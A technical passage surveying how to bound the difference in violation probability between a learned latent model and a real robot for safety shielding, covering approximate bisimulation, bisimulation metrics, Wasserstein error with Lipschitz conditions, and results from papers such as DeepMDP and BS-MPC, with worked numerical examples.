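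Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, set a strict enough condition by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, to ε²/(2n²). Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, which gives a bound of exactly ε/(2n). Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, likewise divide the tolerable error by the horizon to obtain the permitted one-step distance.

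### Approximate bisimulation

Formal verification has its own version of the result. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, study labelled Markov chains, which have no actions. They call two states ε-bisimilar if they are linked by a relation that meets two conditions. First, linked states have the same labels. Second, if one of two linked states moves into some set of states with probability p, the other moves into states linked to that set with probability at least p − ε.

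Bian and Abate prove that, over k steps, the distributions of label sequences from two ε-bisimilar states differ in total variation by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They argue by induction. If the error is at most ε in the first step and at most δ over the remaining k − 1 steps, then it is at most ε + δ − εδ over the whole run. Substituting δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(k−1) gives the bound. The hard part is splitting the transition probabilities of one state into pieces and matching each piece with a piece from the other state that leads to a linked state. They do this with an existing extension of Hall's theorem, a classical result on when such matchings exist. An encoder makes the matching easy, because two outcomes match when they have the same latent state.

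The paper also remarks that the result extends to processes with actions if one considers every policy that chooses actions based on past observations. The stand-in policy σ further extends the result to an agent that observes more than the model contains.

The distance can be understood through a guessing game. A fair coin decides which of two processes runs, and an observer who sees one sequence of labels has to guess which it was. If the distance is f, the best possible observer is right with probability 1/2 + f/2. At α = 0.0006, an observer who saw 50 steps of labels from either the platform robot or its model could identify the source with probability at most 0.515.

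Bian and Abate merge states by dividing the real states into groups whose members share their labels and have distributions over the next group that differ by at most ε. They then pick one state from each group and use its transition probabilities for the whole group. The resulting model satisfies the bound, though some other prediction may have a smaller α. If the slip probability is 0.002 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one, using the dry floor's value for both gives an α of 0.028, while using the midpoint, 0.016, gives 0.014. Using the wet floor's value also gives 0.028, but if a slip can only raise the risk, this error can only make the model overestimate the risk.

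The predictions have to be compared one latent state at a time. Several earlier papers used a looser definition of approximate bisimulation, and Bian and Abate show that it can fail completely within two steps. Suppose the robot has 101 positions, numbered from 0 to 100, and from position k it falls at the next step with probability k/100. Neighbouring positions differ by only 0.01 in this probability, so each is linked to the next. The looser definition compares probabilities only for sets that include everything linked to their members, so any such set containing one of these positions contains all 101. Suppose also that one state always leads to position 0 and another always leads to position 100. Both lead into the set with certainty, so they count as nearly equivalent. Yet within two steps the robot never falls from the first state and always falls from the second. The α defined here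 would reveal this problem, because an encoder that merged the 101 positions would have an α of at least 0.5.

### Where the bound is exact and where it is far too large

If only α and H are known, no better bound exists. Bian and Abate prove this with a very small chain in which the robot never falls in the model, but the real one falls with probability α at every step. After k steps the gap is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.0006 and 50 steps, the gap is 0.0296, close to the simple bound of 0.03.

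On other chains the bound is useless. Suppose a robot moves forever between the left and right sides of a loading bay, far from any edge. At every step the model gives each side probability 0.5, while the true probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. Then α is 0.02 and the bound, 50α, is 1, although the actual gap in fall probability is 0.

The bound can be large even when two states produce label sequences with identical probabilities. Bian and Abate compare two states that both produce the same two label sequences, each with probability 0.5. The random choice between the sequences happens at the first step from one state and at the second step from the other, where the labels are the same until then. The two states are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 0.5, so the two-step bound is 0.75.

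Their worked example, a weather model, is less extreme. The chance of rain depends on humidity and on whether it rained the day before. Humidity is continuous, so they cut it into 1,000 slices. From a dry day with humidity 0.5, the sliced model gives a probability of 0.365437 that two consecutive days of the next three are rainy. They state that the error is at most 0.003, taking ε as 0.001. But their theorem about the slicing guarantees only an ε of 0.002 for 1,000 slices, which would make the bound 0.006. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the true error is about 0.0004, and both bounds are several times larger than that.

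Much of the excess comes from counting every divergence between the runs as a fall. After they diverge, the robot in one run may be only a few centimetres further along the platform, with almost the same risk ahead of it. A tighter bound multiplies each one-step error by the spread in the model's remaining fall probability among the next states that the error confuses. Suppose the model gets the chance of falling at the next step exactly right, and misplaces the robot only among positions where the remaining risk is between 0 and 0.03. Then an α of 0.02 adds at most 50 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.03. The same α made the plain bound vacuous, and it now fits the operator's allowance only because of the strong assumption about the next step.

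### Runs of random length

Fifty steps is the most the robot may take, and many deliveries end sooner, at the dock. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and suppose the latent history shows whether the run has ended. The two runs can part at step t only if they are still together and the model's run is still going, so they part there with probability at most α · P_model(T ≥ t). Adding these up over all t gives α times the expected run length, because the sum of P(T ≥ t) over t = 1, 2, 3, … is the mean of T:

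|p_real − p_model| ≤ α · E_model[T].

A bound that covers every compliant policy must use the longest expected run that any of them can produce in the model. A probabilistic model checker can compute this length without any data from the real robot. If it is 20 steps, an α of 0.0015 is small enough for the platform robot, which is two and a half times the error that the fixed horizon of fifty steps permits. The gain disappears if the shield lets the robot loiter, since some compliant policy will then use all fifty steps.

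The bound needs only the model's run length, even though the real robot could get stuck and never dock. If the real run continues after the model's run has ended, the two runs have already diverged, and the bound counts that divergence.

The derivation never uses the limit of 50, so it also applies to a requirement with no time limit, as long as the longest expected run is finite. If that length is 200 steps, an α of 0.00015 keeps the added risk of ever falling during a delivery within 0.03. If the robot stays parked forever, the expected length is infinite and the bound is necessarily uninformative. Discounting also amounts to a random run length. A run that stops with probability 1 − γ before every step has an expected length of γ/(1 − γ), so the discounted fall probability D differs between model and robot by at most αγ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.98, that is 49α.

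### Averaging the error along the run

So far the worst real state has set the error for every step, even if the robot hardly ever visits it. The coupling permits something finer. After a given latent history and action, the runs part with a probability equal to the distance between the mixture q and the model's prediction. That distance is at most the average of e(s, a) over the real states in the mixture. Averaging again over the histories that the real robot produces, and summing over the steps, gives

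|p_real − p_model| ≤ Σ for t = 0 to H − 1 of E_real[e(s_t, a_t)].

The expectation is over real runs of the shielded policy, and p_model is the risk of its stand-in σ. Strictly, the sum should include only runs that have not yet diverged. Including all runs makes the sum larger, so the inequality still holds.

Suppose the one-step error is 0.01 within half a metre of the edge and 0.0001 elsewhere. The worst-case bound over 50 steps is 0.5. If the shielded policy spends on average two of its 50 steps near the edge, the averaged bound is 2 × 0.01 + 48 × 0.0001 = 0.0248. The real risk is then at most 0.0448, so the robot passes. After retraining, the agent might spend an average of five steps near the edge. The averaged bound would then be 0.0545 and the bound on the real risk 0.0745, so the claim would no longer follow, even though neither the model nor the shield had changed.

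A guarantee for every compliant policy needs a bound on the error in each latent state. Let ē(z, a) be the largest e(s, a) among the real states that the encoder maps to z. The coupling argument also holds when one averages over the model's runs, so the gap is also at most the expected sum of ē(z_t, a_t) over those runs. One can compute the largest value of this sum under any compliant policy in the same way as the highest fall probability. If no compliant policy can average more than two steps near the edge in the model, the figure of 0.0248 holds for all of them, including those the agent has yet to learn. If the largest sum is too high, one can tighten the shield near the edge, where each step adds a hundred times as much error as elsewhere.

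This version still requires the worst error within each latent state. Using the average error along real runs is a weaker requirement, and that average can be estimated from data. However, it must be taken over the states and actions that the shielded robot will visit, and the logs usually come from some other policy.

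## Bounding many temporal properties at once with bisimulation metrics

Most of the bounds so far treat every divergence between the two runs as a possible fall, even in the loading bay, where the robot cannot fall. A bisimulation metric avoids this overcounting. It is a distance between states that is zero exactly when they behave alike forever and small when they nearly do, so confusing two equally harmless positions adds nothing to the bound. If the operator later adds a rule that the robot must stand still for three steps after a slip, the same distance also bounds the error for that rule, provided the labels record slips and standing still.

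### Exact equivalence, and why estimates break it

Under a fixed policy, the robot's behaviour is a labelled Markov chain. A probabilistic bisimulation divides the states of such a chain into groups so that states in the same group have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some such grouping puts them together.

To compare a model with a real system, we put both in a single chain as unconnected parts and compare the real starting state with its latent state. In the loading bay, if "fallen" is the only label, the two real positions and the two modelled ones form one group that the robot never leaves. All four are bisimilar, so the model is exact for properties that depend only on this label, even though its probabilities for the two sides are wrong by 0.02.

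Estimated probabilities rarely match the true ones exactly. *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances* (Van Breugel, 2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 485,421 times in a million flips. A model that approximates the probability of heads as 0.48 is not bisimilar to a model of a fair coin. A hundred million flips then give the better estimate 0.485, but a model with this estimate is not bisimilar to either of the first two. More data doesn't solve the problem, because bisimilarity requires exact equality. Slip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0100001 are no more equivalent than 0.01 and 0.9. Giacalone, Jou and Smolka therefore proposed in 1990 to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1.

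### The distance as a fixed point

The distance that researchers now use most compares two states by their labels and by where they go next:

d(s, t) = max{ label difference, γ · W_d(P(· | s), P(· | t)) }.

The label difference is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d itself as the distance between next states. Because d appears on both sides of the equation, one solves for it by iteration, starting with d = 0 for every pair of states and repeatedly substituting the latest values into the right-hand side. Each iteration accounts for one more future step. For γ below 1, the values converge to the only solution.

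Suppose a robot in state s falls with probability 0.01 per step, a robot in state t falls with probability 0.02, and each otherwise stays where it is. Let γ = 0.9. Both states are at distance 1 from the fallen state, because the labels differ. The cheapest way to turn one next-state distribution into the other matches the falls as far as possible:

| What happens at the next step | Probability | Distance afterwards |
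|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 0.01 | 0 |
| Neither falls | 0.98 | d |
| Only the robot in t falls | 0.01 | 1 |

So d = 0.9 × (0.98d + 0.01), which gives d = 0.009/0.118, or about 0.076. Starting from d = 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 0.009, 0.017, 0.024 and so on, rising toward 0.076.

The discounted fall probabilities are 0.009/0.109 ≈ 0.083 from s and 0.018/0.118 ≈ 0.153 from t. They differ by about 0.070, so the metric is a valid upper bound, about 9% above the actual difference.

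*On the Complexity of Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity* (Chen, van Breugel and Worrell, 2012) connects the metric to couplings. Without a discount (γ = 1), the metric is the smallest probability that the labels of two coupled runs ever differ, among couplings that choose each joint step from the current pair of states. With a discount, it is the same minimum for runs that stop with probability 1 − γ before each step. The coupling that gives the bound 1 − (1 − α)^H is one of these couplings, so the metric for H steps, which minimises over all of them, never exceeds that bound.

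### A bound for every formula in a logic

Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden reached the same distance from logic. Their formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. In the version that Chen and colleagues give, the rules for building a formula are:

- a label has value 1 in states that carry it and 0 elsewhere;
- "A or B" takes the larger of the two values;
- "not A" is 1 minus the value of A;
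- "A minus q" subtracts a constant q but never goes below 0;
- "next A" is γ times the expected value of A after one step.

The distance between two states is the largest difference in value that any formula can produce, so it bounds the difference for each formula. Van Breugel and Worrell started from the Wasserstein distance instead, and later work with Hermida and Makkai showed that the two definitions agree. Chen and colleagues also cite an extension that adds recursive formulas to the logic. These formulas can express "the robot eventually falls", and adding them leaves the distance unchanged.

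The logic also explains the excess in the two-state example. It includes the recursive formula x = "fallen, or (next x) minus 0.009", which resembles a bet that pays 1 at a fall and charges 0.009 per step. From s, the discounted chance of a fall at the next step is exactly 0.009, so the charge cancels it and the value is 0. From t, the value solves x = 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.98x) − 0.009, which gives 0.009/0.118 again. The formula's values at s and t therefore differ by exactly the metric distance. But the formula is not the probability of any event, and including it in the logic gives an operator who cares only about falls a looser bound.

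### Which properties the distance covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the undiscounted metric bounds the difference in probability for every measurable set of label sequences. The bound therefore covers every formula of linear temporal logic, with or without a time limit.

Covering so many properties brings back the problem with "never". For the parked robot with its 10^-6 chance per step of rolling off, the undiscounted distance between model and reality satisfies d = 10^-6 + (1 − 10^-6)d, so it is 1. If the chance of rolling is exactly 0, the equation becomes d = d, which every number solves, and the definition takes the smallest solution, 0. Any nonzero chance of rolling, however small, therefore raises the distance from 0 to 1.

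Labels that the requirement does not need can cause the same jump. Suppose the labels for the loading bay record which side the robot is on. Over 10,000 steps, the probability that the robot is on the more likely side more than 5,100 times is about 0.98 in reality and 0.02 in the model. Over longer runs, these probabilities tend to 1 and 0, so the undiscounted distance is 1, whereas it was 0 with "fallen" as the only label. The distance is more useful if every label that no requirement mentions is left out.

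Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, identify pairs of states that are safe from such jumps. Two states are robustly bisimilar if some coupling brings them to the same state with probability 1. Small changes to the transition probabilities, including changes that add new transitions, then leave the distance small. For example, if a fair coin and a coin whose chance of tails is 0.5 + ε are each tossed until they land tails, the distance between the two processes is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is at most 2ε. The earlier bound for runs of random length also gives 2ε, since the error per toss is ε and a fair coin needs two tosses on average. The robot's deliveries that end at the dock can therefore have a stable undiscounted distance, provided that each run stops when the delivery ends and both systems share that final state.

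A discount removes the jump. With γ = 0.99, the distance for the parked robot is about 0.0001. However, the discounted metric covers only properties of the labels that appear before the random stop, and with γ = 0.9 a run lasts nine steps on average. Converting the metric into a 50-step bound requires dividing by 0.9^50, which turns the 0.076 into nearly 15.

The operator's requirement needs neither version. Start with the label difference as the distance, and apply the rule without a discount exactly 50 times. The result is the smallest probability, among the step-by-step couplings, that the labels differ within 50 steps. It therefore bounds the gap for every property that the labels of those steps settle. In the two-state example, the figures are:

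| | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 50 steps | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in fall probability | 0.070 | 0.241 | 0 |
| Largest gap for any event | 0.070 | 0.241 | 0.252 |
| Metric | 0.076 | 0.318 | 0.5 |
| Bound from α = 0.01 alone | 0.083 | 0.395 | 1 |

The fall gap in the last column is 0 because both robots eventually fall with probability 1. The event with the largest gap in that column is a fall within 69 steps. Over a 50-step horizon, the metric is tighter than the bound from α but still overstates the true gap by about a third.

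### Branching and linear distances

Part of the excess comes from how the metric compares systems. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, call a distance linear if it depends only on the probability of each set of runs. The largest difference in any event's probability is a linear distance. A bisimulation metric is a branching distance, because it also compares what could still happen from each state along the way.

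Suppose the real robot reaches a wet or a dry floor with equal probability at the first step, and both floors have the same label. On a wet floor it falls at the second step, and on a dry floor it never falls. The model has a single floor state, from which the robot falls at the second step with probability 0.5. The two systems produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities, so every linear distance between them is 0. But the wet and dry floors are each at distance 0.5 from the model's floor state, so the undiscounted bisimulation metric between the starting states is 0.5.

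Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2017), in *Converging from Branching to Linear Metrics on Markov Chains*, show how to close this gap. They prove that the largest difference over all formulas of linear temporal logic equals the largest difference over all events on labels. They also define metrics whose couplings match k steps at a time. In the wet-floor example, matching two steps at a time reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0, because the coupling can pair each whole outcome with its counterpart. The metrics fall towards the linear distance as k grows, provided each k is a multiple of the last. Otherwise, a larger k can give a larger distance. For example, two states in the paper are equivalent when matched three steps at a time but not when matched four at a time.

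For a robot with a fixed policy, the 0.5 was entirely excess. It is less clearly excess for an agent that reads the camera. Suppose the robot may stop after the first step, and its camera shows whether the floor is wet. An agent that continues only on a wet floor falls with probability 0.5. The corresponding agent in the model continues half the time regardless of the floor, and falls with probability 0.25. Comparing runs under a policy that always continues would not have revealed this gap of 0.25, so the branching comparison is useful for a guarantee that covers such agents.

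### The cost of computing each distance

When all transition probabilities are known, the metrics are much easier to compute than the exact linear distance:

| Quantity | Cost for a finite chain |
|---|---|
| Whether two states are bisimilar | Polynomial time |
| Discounted metric | Polynomial time, exact |
| Undiscounted metric | Polynomial time, exact, with a heavier method |
| Largest gap for any event on labels | NP-hard to compute |

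Chen and colleagues compute the discounted metric by applying its defining rule repeatedly, solving a minimum-cost flow problem for each pair of states in each round. After n rounds the error is at most γ^n, so an accuracy of 0.001 takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. They then recover the exact value by rounding to a nearby fraction.

Without a discount, repetition can give a value far from the true distance. For the parked robot, a thousand rounds give about 0.001, although the true distance is 1. Because the values rise from below, stopping early gives an underestimate, which is useless as a safety bound. *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell, 2008) offers only an approximation. The later polynomial-time method of Chen and colleagues uses the ellipsoid algorithm, a general technique for linear programs.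 The 50-step version avoids underestimation because 50 rounds give its exact value.

The linear distance is harder to compute than the bisimulation metric. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer) gives a polynomial-time test for whether the linear distance equals 1 and methods for approximating it. It also gives a small chain in which the distance is √2/4, which is irrational, whereas the bisimulation metric is always rational when the transition probabilities are. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) later proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. The bisimulation metric is therefore useful as a polynomial-time upper bound on the linear distance, even if the bound is loose.

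All these methods require the transition probabilities of both systems, and those of the real robot are unknown. Daca and colleagues assume access only to runs of the systems and a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. They prove that, under these assumptions, no procedure that is guaranteed to stop can estimate the largest difference in probability between the two systems over all events. As in the proof by Yang and colleagues, the obstacle is a pair of systems that cannot be told apart from finite data. Here the pair is a fair coin and a coin with a tiny bias, which are at distance 1 over infinite runs. This problem does not arise for a property over 50 steps.

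They can estimate a weaker quantity, the largest difference in the probability of any single finite label sequence. This is enough for the platform robot if "fallen" is the only label, because "no fall within 50 steps" is then exactly one sequence. With more labels, the safe runs spread over many sequences, and the differences may be small for each sequence but large in total.

Measuring branching distances requires an even more demanding experiment. As Daca and colleagues note, bisimulation corresponds to a tester who can save the system's current state and restart from it repeatedly. A simulator allows this, but a tester can't keep returning a real robot to the same spot half a metre from an edge, with the same tyre wear and the same patch of water under it.

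### One policy or every allowed action

The chains so far had a fixed policy. For a decision process, the metric for all actions takes the worst case:

d(s, t) = max{ label difference, max over a of γ · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) }.

The alternative is an on-policy metric, which first averages over the actions that a given policy takes and then compares the results. Castro proposed it in 2020 because the maximum over actions takes a lot of computation in large or continuous systems.

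Averaging over the policy's actions can hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose the platform has an edge on the left of state s and on the right of state t, and a policy turns left or right with equal probability in both. The agent falls half the time from either state, so the on-policy distance can be 0. If the agent is retrained to always turn left, it falls from s but is safe in t. An on-policy metric is enough for one frozen policy, but a shield whose guarantee must still hold after retraining needs a metric that takes the maximum over all actions, or over all those the shield allows.

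The shield must also allow the same actions in the states being compared. The derivation of Hα met this condition by comparing runs in the same latent state. Runs that are a small distance apart may be in different latent states, and the shield may allow an action in one that it blocks in the other. The stand-in policy would then take a blocked action in the model, and the proved limit of 0.02 would not apply to it. One remedy is to include the set of allowed actions in each state's label, so that states with different sets are at distance 1. If the shield stores a violation budget, the state must include that too. Changing the label and state in this way gives up some of the metric's advantage, because two harmless positions no longer count as alike if the shield treats them differently.

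Actions also make the metric harder to compute, because the computation becomes a game in which one player picks the action that maximizes the distance between the states and the other picks the coupling that minimizes it. Iteration still works if there is a discount or a fixed horizon, but without either, the polynomial-time result for Markov chains no longer applies.

### Encoders trained to approximate the metric

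Since the metric shows which states are safe to merge, several groups have trained encoders to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual method, which trains an encoder to map observations to vectors so that the distance between two vectors matches the on-policy metric between the two observations. Irrelevant detail, such as a moving background, should then disappear from the vectors because it changes neither the rewards nor what follows.

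The method needs a Wasserstein distance for every pair of observations it compares. Castro and colleagues (2021) avoid computing one in MICo, which draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them. Ordinary samples are enough to estimate this average, but independent movement is a poor coupling, so the result is a valid but loose upper bound on the metric. Applied to the labels of the two-state example with γ = 0.9, MICo gives a distance of about 0.21, compared with 0.076 for the metric. It also puts s at a distance of about 0.15 from itself, because two independent copies of the same robot rarely fall at the same moment.

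*Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) applies the approach of Zhang and colleagues to a planner that chooses actions by simulating them in a latent space. The method, BS-MPC, adds one term to the training loss of an existing planner, TD-MPC. For each pair of states from stored experience, the term penalises any mismatch between the distance between their latent codes and the difference in their rewards plus a discounted distance between their predicted next codes.

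The change made learning more stable. On 26 simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, TD-MPC often did well for about a million steps and then collapsed, while BS-MPC kept improving or held its level. BS-MPC also got higher reward than TD-MPC in all five tasks tested with unrelated driving videos in the background. The extra term needed separate tuning for different environments. The experiments measured reward and did not test any safety requirement.

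The paper also has a theorem. It groups states into clusters of radius ε, and writes 𝓛 for the encoder's largest error in reproducing the metric over all pairs of states. The best achievable discounted reward in the real system and in the clustered one then differ by at most

(2ε + 2𝓛) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)),

where c is the weight that the metric gives to the future. A second theorem extends this to the total reward along a trajectory. Both concern the optimal policy for the task, assume that training converges to it, and assume access to the true dynamics and rewards. They do not bound the violation probability of an arbitrary compliant policy.

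Even if falling were the "reward", so that the bound applied to a discounted fall probability, the bound would be too loose to be useful. With γ = c = 0.98 and ε = 𝓛 = 0.001, it is 10. Reducing it to 0.03 would require ε + 𝓛 to be at most 0.000006.

### Why a low training loss certifies nothing

An encoder can achieve a perfect loss by discarding all information about its observations. Suppose the stored experience contains no falls and every step earned the same reward. If the encoder gives every observation the same code and the model always predicts that code, then the distance between any two codes, the difference in reward, and the distance between the predicted next codes are all 0. The bisimulation term and the error in predicting the next code are therefore also 0, even though the encoder does not distinguish the middle of the platform from its edge.

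Less extreme versions occur in practice. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) found that when rewards are sparse, the size of the codes depends unstably on the reward signal. Falls are a particularly sparse signal, because a well-run robot rarely falls. The paper also traced further failures to learned dynamics models with too few constraints. Its remedies were to limit the size of the codes, add artificial rewards for exploration and regularise the latent space. These make collapse less likely, but they do not measure how much error remains.

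The loss also differs from the quantity in the theorem because it is an average over sampled pairs, while 𝓛 is a maximum over all pairs. If one state in a thousand is near the edge, only about one pair in five hundred includes such a state, so a large error there barely changes the average. The target that the encoder is trained to match is also computed from the encoder's own codes and the learned model's predictions. A close match shows that the encoder and the model are consistent with each other, but both can still be wrong about the robot.

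BS-MPC also approximates by predicting a single next code instead of a distribution. Suppose one action leads to the centre of the platform, and another leads to the left or right edge with equal probability. If the codes follow position, the average next code is the centre in both cases, so the distance between the two predictions is 0 even though the Wasserstein distance between the true outcomes is large. Comparing averages can only understate that distance, which is the unsafe kind of error for a shield.

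Such an encoder can still be used. After training, the encoder is fixed, so the latent model built on it has a definite one-step error, whatever loss was used. The derivation of the finite-horizon bound applies if fresh data show that this error is small enough in the states the shielded robot can reach, but a training loss of zero can't substitute for that evidence.

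## Wasserstein error and the Lipschitz conditions it needs

In a continuous latent space, the one-step error α is often 1 even for an excellent model, because total variation is as large for a prediction that is 1 mm off as for one that is completely wrong. The bound computed from α is then vacuous. The Wasserstein distance for the same prediction is 1 mm, which better reflects the model's accuracy.

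Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, made this case for learned models and tested which measure of a model's error best predicts the harm it does. In each of 100,000 trials, they generated a random process with ten states and a random model of it, then compared the model's error with the error in the values it predicted. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error tracked the value error best. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage. The distance between states is informative only where nearby states have similar consequences, which is not the case at the edge of a platform.

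### A small error at a hard boundary

Suppose failure begins at position 1 metre. The robot's true next position is 1.001 and the model predicts 0.999. The Wasserstein error is only 0.002, but the violation probability is 0 in the model and 1 in reality. Even if a better model brings the positions to 1.000001 and 0.999999, the two probabilities still differ by 1. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the Wasserstein error can limit the violation probability.

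Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, describes the same discontinuity in power and cooling systems, which may not recover from even one action that breaks a physical limit. The important quantity there is the probability of exceeding the limit at all, and the average prediction error is a poor guide to it.

To turn distance into risk, one needs a limit on how fast the risk changes with the state. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs. For example, if f(x) is the probability of a fall from position x and K is 0.01 per cm, then moving the robot by 1 cm changes its risk by at most 0.01. Under any coupling of P and Q, the average difference in f is at most K times the average distance, and the best coupling gives

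|E_P f − E_Q f| ≤ K · W(P, Q).

At the platform's edge the risk jumps, so no finite K exists.

### The DeepMDP value bound

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) applies this inequality at every step of a run. A DeepMDP is a latent model trained to predict the next reward and the next latent state. L_R is its error in the reward, and L_P is the Wasserstein distance between the encoded true next state and the predicted one. For now, both are maxima over all states and actions. The policy sees only latent states. V is the policy's expected discounted reward in the real system, V̄ is the same quantity in the model, and K_V is the Lipschitz constant of V̄.

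Let G be the largest gap between the real and modelled value of any state and action. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_R. The difference in future value splits into two parts:

E V(s′) − E V̄(z′) = [E V(s′) − E V̄(φ(s′))] + [E V̄(φ(s′)) − E V̄(z′)],

where s′ is the real next state and z′ the model's. The first bracket compares real and modelled values at the same place, so it is at most G. The second applies one function, V̄, to two distributions that are at most L_P apart, so it is at most K_V · L_P. After discounting, G ≤ L_R + γ K_V L_P + γG, and hence

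G ≤ (L_R + γ K_V L_P) / (1 − γ).

Gelada and colleagues also prove a version in which L_R and L_P are averages over the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent on each state and action. This distribution is unchanged after one more step, so the same recursion works for the average gap. The result bounds only the average gap over the states the policy visits. If runs last 50 steps and all start at the loading point, that point accounts for one visit in 50, and the gap there could be 50 times the average. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to new policies, provided each action's probability stays within set factors of its probability under the policy that gathered the data.

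The bound applies to safety if the first fall gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The value is then the discounted fall probability D, and L_R is 0 if the encoder preserves labels. With γ = 0.98, the real and modelled values of D differ by at most 49 · K_V · L_P. If K_V were 0.01 per cm and L_P were half a millimetre per step, they would differ by at most 0.0245.

L_P can only be interpreted together with K_V. Dividing every latent code by 100 divides L_P by 100, which makes the training loss look excellent, but it also multiplies K_V by 100, so the bound doesn't change.

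### What keeps K_V finite

Let K_R be the Lipschitz constant of the model's reward. Let K_P be that of its transitions, so that two latent states a distance d apart lead, under the same action, to next-state distributions at most K_P · d apart. Their rewards differ by at most K_R · d now, by K_R · K_P · d one step later, and so on. With discounting, the sum is

K_V ≤ K_R · (1 + γK_P + (γK_P)² + …) = K_R / (1 − γK_P),

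which is finite only if γK_P is below 1. For γ = 0.98, K_V is at most 8.5 K_R when K_P is 0.9, 50 K_R when K_P is 1 and 98 K_R when K_P is 1.01. From about 1.0204 upwards the formula gives no bound at all. Gelada and colleagues call this condition "relatively strong", and note that it becomes unnecessary when every run ends after a finite time.

The formula holds only for policies that ignore the state and for the policy that is best in the model. When the reward is given for falling, the best policy is the most dangerous one, which is the one a safety guarantee has to cover. But the proof assumes that the same actions are available in every state, and a shield breaks this assumption. If the shield blocks "forward" at 49 cm from the edge and allows it at 51 cm, the worst-case risk can jump between the two positions even though the dynamics are smooth.

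A hard edge makes K_R itself infinite, because the reward jumps from 0 to 1. Gelada and colleagues suggest that other distances might cope better with a value function that is steep in only a small region. They state that for one of these, the energy distance, the bound uses the total change in the value function instead of its steepest slope. That bound would be finite for a step from 0 to 1, which has a total change of 1, but it fails in the boundary example. By their definition, the energy distance between positions 1.001 and 0.999 is 0.004, yet the violation probabilities differ by 1. In one dimension, the bound does hold if the energy distance is replaced by the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, which is 1 here.

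### How position error grows over fifty steps

With a fixed horizon the series always has a finite sum, though it may be a large one. Asadi and colleagues bound the distance between the real and predicted distributions after n steps by

Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)),

where Δ is the largest one-step Wasserstein error. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds at most Δ. One may use either the model's constant or the real system's, whichever is smaller. Over 50 steps:

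| K | Growth factor | Position error at step 50 if Δ is 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.95 | 1 cm |
| 1 | 50 | 5 cm |
| 1.1 | 1,164 | 1.16 m |

The bound is exact for a system that multiplies the position by K at each step and a model that does the same but adds Δ.

Even a robot that coasts at constant speed can have K above 1. If its state is its position and speed, and each step adds a tenth of the speed to the position, two robots with slightly different speeds drift apart. In Euclidean distance, K is about 1.05, which gives a growth factor of 218 over 50 steps. Walls can make K larger. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid in which a wall can stop one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves on, so the distance between them doubles and their constant is 2. The growth factor over 50 steps is then about 10^15, although two agents can never be further apart than the grid is wide.

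All these figures are distances, but the operator's limit is a probability. Converting a distance into a probability at a hard edge also requires noise in the motion, a margin before the edge, or discrete latent states.

### Noise that smooths the boundary

Random motion makes the probability of falling change gradually near the edge instead of jumping from 0 to 1. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm to both positions in the boundary example, the robot falls with probability 0.508 and the model predicts 0.492, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.016. Gelada and colleagues make a similar point about the game Pong. If the game were deterministic, the value of a state would be a step function of the paddle's position, but randomness in the controls turns the step into a slope.

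The figure of 0.016 depends on the error being a plain shift. A Wasserstein error of the same size could come entirely from outcomes that the model places just short of the edge but that really lie just past it. Suppose the model's probability density near the edge is at most C. A probability mass m next to the edge then occupies a width of at least m/C. Carrying it across means moving it an average distance of at least m/(2C), which requires a Wasserstein error of at least m²/(2C). A one-step Wasserstein error W can therefore change the immediate fall probability by at most √(2CW), which is 0.18 with 5 cm of noise and W = 0.2 cm. Because of the square root, reducing this bound tenfold requires an error a hundred times smaller.

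Abate, Soudjani and their co-authors use noise in another way, for stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous states, random disturbances and sometimes discrete modes. They start from a known continuous process, cut its state space into cells and replace each cell by one state of a finite model. Because of the noise, two positions in the same cell have nearly the same distribution over next positions. *FAUST²* (2014) presents a software tool that does this and gives the error in the next-step probabilities as

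E = h · δ · (volume of the state space),

where δ is the largest cell diameter and h is the Lipschitz constant of the transition density with respect to the current state. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) obtains such constants by maximising the partial derivatives of the density. In one example the constant is 1/(σ²√(2πe)), the steepest slope of a normal density with standard deviation σ.

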